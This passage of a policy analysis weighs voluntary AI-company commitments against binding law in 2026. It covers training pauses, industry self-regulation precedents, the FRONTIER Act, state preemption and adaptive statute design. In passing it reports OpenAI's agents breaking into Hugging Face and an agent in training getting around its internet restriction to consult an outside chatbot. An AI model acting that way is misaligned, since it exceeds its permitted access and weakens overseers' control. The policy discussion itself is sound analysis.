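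Progress since then has mostly been administrative. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The first deadlines came more than two months after the signing, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the agreement "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would embarrass itself in front of the president. Avoiding that embarrassment may well be a strong motive for companies that want federal contracts or permission to sell chips abroad, but only as long as the president cares about the Accord.

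### What did companies give up in 2026?

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that the company announced on 18 August that it had paused pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, six days after restarting that run.

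A second, wider pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI soon said it was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that work would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. By mid-November OpenAI was arranging for METR to study its largest reinforcement learning run, so large-scale training had probably resumed or was about to.

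Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it is evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But OpenAI acted after its own agents had misbehaved, when it was also facing lawsuits and investigations. Companies may still be unwilling to stop before an accident happens.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American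 developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. The wait gives staff time to study the model but slows research very little. Suppose Anthropic trains a new model every 60 days and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. Without the wait, 60 days of work with the new model would achieve as much as 72 days with the old one. With the wait, staff would use the old model for the first 14 days and the new one for the remaining 46, and would achieve as much as in 69 days with the old model, or about 4% less. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants Congress to require, would reduce progress by 17%.

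Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime. Its main autumn releases were Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. It then announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

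Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it has started training one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone will decide when the safety work is good enough for training to begin. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. METR's team inside the company might be able to check both if Anthropic lets it see the training schedule and publish its findings.

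The best outside evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow it down compared with its competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the commentary accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The filing also shows that part of the November announcement was already public.

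Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it made headlines, but funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. In October Amodei had described a longer delay, saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Selected companies could use Mythos Preview for part of that time, so Anthropic did not give up all the business from the model.

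Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its delays are. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things Amodei proposes in his November essay (Common Dreams, 2026). Voluntary delays leave Anthropic in control, because it can end them whenever a competitor gets too close.

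The delay also did not spread to everyone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, if Freedom Bunker's count is right. Amodei believes that good practices spread anyway, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the AI race by staying ahead. thezvi objects that such a company draws its competitors into both races, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

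### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws and wanted to repair their reputation. At the end of the 1980s their trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care, which committed them to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members reported their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

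In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with chemical companies that had not joined. They used the toxic releases that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and adjusted for differences such as size. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

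King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined so that the other members' good reputation would hide their own poor records. Customers couldn't tell heavy polluters from clean companies, so a heavy polluter gained as much from the Responsible Care logo as a clean company did. The study doesn't prove that membership caused the slower improvement, because companies with worse pollution were more likely to join and may have had harder problems to solve. But it doesn't support the idea that a public promise without penalties makes an industry improve faster.

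Two later studies by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. An explosion damages the owner's factory, while pollution mostly affects the neighbours. A voluntary programme can spread good methods among companies that already have a reason to use them. AI developers would similarly be quick to share a way to stop agents from deleting customers' files, but slower to adopt a safeguard that only protects third parties.

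### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO presented the grades at a private annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly was in the room when his peers found out.

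The companies faced pressure beyond embarrassment, because each had good reason to care how the others ran their reactors. They insure one another against damage to their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and charges more when a plant's grade is poor. Under federal law, every reactor owner must also help pay if an accident at any plant causes harm to the public that exceeds that plant's own insurance. Three Mile Island had also shown them that one company's mistake could bring new rules and public hostility on all of them.

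For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but it had no power to close the plant, and little changed until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did so. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that its managers were still not fixing the problem, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

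Reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because it covered every plant, with no plants outside it for comparison, and the NRC tightened its rules at the same time. INPO also keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, which may make staff more candid but means the public has to trust it. Neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors stopped the corrosion at Davis-Besse in time.

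### When do voluntary measures work?

Companies readily keep promises that demand little of them or protect them from harm. For difficult promises that mainly protect other people, the experience of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, suggests that companies need pressure from peers who stand to lose money and a regulator that can act when that pressure fails. AI developers face little such pressure from peers and little threat of action by a regulator.

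| | American nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for one company's disaster | The company, and the other reactor owners above a set amount | The company, as far as it can, and otherwise the victims |
| Competition | When INPO began, most operators were local monopolies | Each can take customers and staff from the others |
| Who sees an outside assessment | The other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Depends on the evaluator's contract with the developer |
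| Who can stop a company that ignores criticism | The NRC, which can shut a plant | No federal agency has a law written for this purpose |
| Who takes part | Every operator | Six American companies signed the Accord |

The difference in competition matters most for measures that slow a company down. A nuclear operator that shut a reactor for repairs in the 1980s lost money, but its customers couldn't switch to another utility. It could also share a repair method without helping a competitor. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers permanently, and one that explains its safety methods may reveal how it trains its models.

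AI companies' promises have become more specific since 2023. A promise to wait 14 days or to hire an auditor by a deadline is much clearer than a promise to empower a team. Embedded evaluators have also given outsiders a partial view of two leading developers. The record on the other two tests is poor. Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to pause because its competitors hadn't made the same one. The pauses of 2026 were real sacrifices as far as anyone can tell, but each lasted only as long as the company thought necessary, and none required a competitor to pause.

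The companies could copy some of INPO's methods without waiting for Congress. The chief executives who signed the Accord could meet to share their auditors' findings, leaving out product plans that might help them collude. An insurer could demand an independent assessment before covering a developer. Developers could also agree to share the cost of disasters. If five of them split any damage above $1 billion equally and one caused $101 billion of damage, each would owe $20 billion of the excess, so the other four would have a strong reason to want that company's agents under control. But the most reckless developers would gain the most from such a pool, so careful ones might refuse to join. Congress solved this problem in the nuclear industry by requiring every reactor owner to pay.

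## Should binding law come first, and can it keep up?

Congress requires nuclear reactor owners to share the cost of one another's accidents, and it could require the same of AI developers. But such a law might take years to pass, while a company can change its own rules in a week. People who agree that frontier AI needs oversight therefore disagree about whether voluntary commitments or laws should come first.

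### The case for starting with promises

In September, Amodei thought that misaligned agents might be able to cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. The new Congress first meets in January 2027. Even if it passed a law in its first hundred days, developers would probably still be preparing to comply when such agents appeared. Amodei concluded that companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

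An early law may also regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for, such as hiring or credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add them while they were negotiating the bill. If they had passed the first draft quickly, the law would have had no rules for the models that now cause the most concern.

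Companies can try out a rule before lawmakers make it permanent. Anthropic treats its 14-day wait before using a new model to develop more capable ones as an experiment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. After a few models, Anthropic should know how much research it loses to the wait and whether its staff learn anything useful in two weeks. A legislator choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day wait has almost no evidence of this kind, and will get it only if Anthropic publishes the results.

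The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for patience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather make society resilient and reduce uncertainty first. They wrote this before the Hugging Face attack, and a slow economic transformation doesn't rule out a fast cyberattack. Their argument is a good reason to hesitate before banning a technology, but a poor reason to delay requiring accident reports, which would reduce uncertainty.

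### The case for starting with law

Unlike Anthropic's old promise to pause, a statute still applies when a company's leadership changes or a competitor catches up. Amodei now puts more weight on this point. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Companies that act first also influence what the law later requires. Developers' own safety policies became a model for the laws in California and New York. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) now asks Congress to use those two laws and a similar one in Illinois as a starting point for national rules, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Still, a practice that suited a few companies in 2023 could become a national requirement without any legislator comparing it with the alternatives.

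Copying a company's practice into law may not preserve what was good about it. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own scaling policy, and suspects that companies will produce one document for the law and another "for real".

Voluntary schemes may also reduce the pressure for a statute, because politicians can point to an agreement and say that somebody is dealing with the problem. The chemical industry started Responsible Care partly for this reason. In 2026, the pressure seems to have grown despite the voluntary schemes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some of them were probably more worried about electricity bills than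 about rogue AI agents.

The White House has stopped at least one state bill by opposing it directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill, which passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

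A country can pursue voluntary commitments and binding law at the same time. For example, a developer can commit to waiting 14 days before using its new model while Congress debates whether to require 60. The two approaches conflict when a company uses its promise as an argument against a law, or when a law requires a practice before anybody has tried it.

### How long does a law take?

The EU's AI Act took more than five years from proposal to full enforcement against frontier developers. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could fine their developers from 2 August 2026.

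Other parts will take longer. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on the same day in August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply had not been ready in time. Neither postponement affects the rules for frontier models.

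American states have moved faster. California's frontier law began as a bill in January 2025 and took effect a year later, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

AI's abilities can change a great deal in that time. One common measure is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are faster, and in May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at just over four months, using a stricter success rate. Over a two-year delay, task length would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four.

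The table shows how far the measure would grow if a law proposed today took as long as each of these did.

| Delay | Months | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bill to first duties | 12 | 3 times | 8 times |
| New York, bill to first duties | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
| Two years | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| EU, proposal to fines for general-purpose models | 63 | About 500 times | About 55,000 times |

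If AI models could do an hour's work when a legislator introduced a bill, models two years later could therefore do 11 to 64 hours of work, or up to eight full working days.

Nobody should take the largest numbers literally, since few trends continue unchanged for five years. METR also considers measurements above about 16 hours unreliable because its tests include too few longer tasks, and a leading Anthropic model reached that level in spring 2026. Researchers therefore can't currently check whether the best models still follow the trend. Task length is also an imperfect proxy for risk. Stealing a password may take a skilled person ten minutes and cause more harm than a month of ordinary programming, and a model that can work for 64 hours may have better safeguards than one that can work for one hour.

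The delay matters much more for some rules than for others. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours works just as well for a model that is 64 times as capable. But a test of whether a model can work alone for an hour would be worthless by then, because every frontier model would pass it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones. The details below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office.

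| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, and reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
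| Very large | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike California's SB 813, the bill would require the biggest developers to hire a licensed private overseer. A new under secretary of commerce would license these overseers and write the detailed rules.

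The overseer would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Under this definition, a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Elected officials might reasonably refuse that risk, but the bill would let a private body hired by the developer accept it.

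The Act will be slow to take effect even if things go well. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the new Congress then passed it in July 2027, large developers would have until July 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. That is two years after the bill first appeared, a delay that corresponds to the factor of 64 in the table. The one-year grace period seems unnecessary for companies that California already requires to publish frameworks.

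OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI's own blueprint, published in June, includes many of the same duties. It also asks Congress to give the federal testing centre a permanent legal basis and then require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under this plan, the centre could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

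OpenAI reasonably wants a deadline, because an overworked agency could otherwise delay a harmless model for months. But its solution would reward companies for keeping the centre weak. If developers released 20 major models a year and the centre had enough staff to evaluate 12 in time, eight would go out untested, and a developer that lobbied against the centre's budget would improve the chances that its own models were among them.

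### Who may write stricter rules?

A modest federal act could weaken oversight overall if it preempts (displaces) state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden state rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

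In a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said of that idea, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over three years, task length would grow by a factor of about 35 at the slower rate and 512 at the faster one. States would be unable to respond during that time.

In the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association's own economist assumed. The estimate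 also covers AI laws of every kind, and hardly any of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 were about frontier safety. OpenAI itself says that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws share common requirements, so it is hard to argue that they are already an unworkable patchwork.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline under which federal law would set a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving in place those that protect people more. She had not released the text by the end of the month. Judges would probably have to decide which laws are "more protective", and some cases would be difficult. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but exempt companies that the federal law covers.

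The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the FTC said in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges to the original.

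### Can this Congress or the next one pass a law?

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Those majorities are comfortable for investigations, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass them. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats alone would be 31 votes short in a full House and 11 short in the Senate.

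In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) wrote in September that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Trump has since signed the voluntary Accord, which leaves room for a later law. He could accept a bill close to the Accord or one that preempts state laws, but Democrats have less reason to offer preemption now that they control the House.

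The parties cooperate on AI to some extent. Lau and colleagues mention a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen House members, and Republicans have co-sponsored both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The revised bill would reportedly add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These changes may strengthen the bill but lose the Republican support it would need to become law before Trump's term ends in 2029.

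### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offers what he calls an early outline of a law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI gives a full summary.

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
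2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
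5. An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and could stop a developer from training or deploying a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. The essay proposes no figures.

The second principle fixes the main weakness of Amodei's June proposal, which focused on releases and would not have covered OpenAI's internal agents. He also wants federal law to set a minimum standard in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect careless companies from lawsuits.

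The fourth principle, a waiting period, is the most original. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. If AI systems did all the research, and each model could build a successor within a month that worked 50% faster, twelve generations in a year would make research about 130 times as fast. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, making research about 5 times as fast, while a 60-day wait would allow about six, making it about 11 times as fast.

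Even a fivefold speed-up would be enormous. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short and is quoted in Common Dreams as saying that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". Developers could also avoid the waits, because the rule applies only to models that are much more capable than the last. A developer could split one 60% improvement into five of about 10% each and claim that none of them triggered the wait. To prevent this, the agency would need to measure progress from a fixed starting point instead of from the previous model.

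Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the second and fifth principles. They argue that regulators can't approve models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a regulator should slow everyone by default, as under the fourth principle, instead of relying on thresholds. thezvi supports most of the plan but worries that a company acting in bad faith could easily satisfy the first principle with an empty report.

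Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the draft bill Anthropic promoted in October would have overridden some state laws, a step the essay opposed a month later. Amodei says he will now make the five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to support it publicly.

Other critics think Amodei's plan gives government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam's argument overlooks at least one safeguard. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that officials would have to follow a clear procedure before blocking a model. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon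 shows why a procedure alone may not reassure a company.

Le Pogam also says that rules designed for companies with large legal teams will let those companies keep newcomers out. Sacks fears much the same, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's law would place no duties on a start-up that only builds products on other companies' models, but it would place them on a newcomer trying to train a frontier model. A 90-day wait could hurt that newcomer more than it would hurt a rival with several models to work on.

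### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think neither promises nor Amodei's kind of law is enough. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compares the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government has comprehensive rules and an agency to protect the public.

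Developers can now do as they like while Congress does nothing, but under the ban they would lose money every month without rules, so the industry would lobby for an agency instead of against one. The danger is that companies losing billions of dollars would press for any agency, however weak, in order to restart.

The definition of superintelligence would cause problems. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably meet the first two. METR found that AI was probably accelerating Anthropic's work, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet only one criterion, the ban would cover systems that millions of people may already use. If it had to meet them all, a developer might avoid the ban by making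 a very powerful model easy to switch off.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei should say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every country, and explain why he is so confident about safety. These are reasonable questions, since Amodei's first objection depends on China continuing to develop AI during a pause, and his second depends on a safety case that nobody can yet make convincingly.

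The ban also faces the same Congress and president as every milder bill, so it is unlikely to become law sooner. Its supporters did find some unexpected agreement hours after Amodei's essay appeared, when Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (The Business Times' *Beyond our control*). They didn't endorse a ban, but their proposal would also set a ceiling on what companies may build.

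### Laws that can change

A legislature can write a law that is quicker to update than it was to pass. There are several ways to do this, and each gives someone a new opportunity to weaken or abuse the law.

Congress could put **broad duties in the statute and leave technical rules to an agency**, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and requires a review at least once a year. An overseer would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. These are good provisions, since a tester may otherwise keep selling methods that no longer work.

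Another clause would weaken the law over time. It lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a dangerous model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 0.75 × 10^26 in 2028 and no longer be covered. Only Congress could bring it back under the law. The clause also gives companies a reason to lobby for higher thresholds, because each change can release companies from the law but never add any.

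Review duties don't guarantee reviews either. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a court ordered it to complete a review. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also exposes an agency with broad duties to more lawsuits, because the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress should therefore say explicitly which terms the agency may define.

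**Temporary emergency powers** suit dangers that nobody foresaw. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a first order based on a preliminary finding, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

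Such a power doesn't become obsolete easily, because it is defined by a danger rather than a test. But officials can abuse it more easily. Forty-five days without its model would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue about $6 billion, enough to make its chief executive hesitate to criticise the president. Renewal can also become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year. A judge should have to approve any order that lasts more than a few days.

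An **expiry date** forces lawmakers to look at a rule again, but it also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a federal programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists, and inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites. An AI law could avoid this by letting only its numerical thresholds expire, so that developers' duties stay in force. In the earlier hacking test example, a model reached the checkpoint when it broke into more than 20 of 100 simulated networks. The law could automatically lower that number to 15 if the agency missed its yearly review. Developers would want the review to happen on time, and their lobbyists might ask Congress to give the agency enough staff.

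Finally, a voluntary practice could become binding on a set date. The AI Act came close to this for general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them, and in the meantime they could follow a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. This gave regulators a year to see how companies behaved, and companies knew in advance when fines could start.

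OpenAI's blueprint has no such date. Mandatory evaluations would begin only once the testing centre has enough expertise and capacity, so a hostile administration could postpone them indefinitely by not hiring staff. With a fixed date, the main risk is that the companies write the practice that becomes law. Legislators can reduce that risk by adopting the purpose of a company's practice and leaving the method open. For instance, they could require a wait before a new model helps build its successor, without adopting Anthropic's 14 days or its definition of safety research.

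An illustrative law could combine these designs. It would start with the duties that don't depend on knowing the right test.

| Time after enactment | What happens | Protection against capture | Protection against obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Developers report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators | Congress also receives the incident reports | The duties don't mention any particular test |
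| 30 days | Officials can suspend a model for 72 hours | Only a judge can extend the order | Covers any imminent danger of mass harm |
| 6 months | A 60-day wait applies to every frontier developer unless the agency sets another length between 30 and 90 days | The agency must publish its reasons | The agency can change the length without a new law |
| 12 months | The agency's first capability thresholds take effect | No developer has a vote on them | They tighten automatically if the agency misses a yearly review |

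At the four-month doubling rate, task length would grow by about a fifth in the first 30 days and eightfold in the first year. The delay would still matter little for the duties that begin first, because a company that already reports incidents to California can send the same reports to Washington, and one that already has evaluators on site only has to let them stay.
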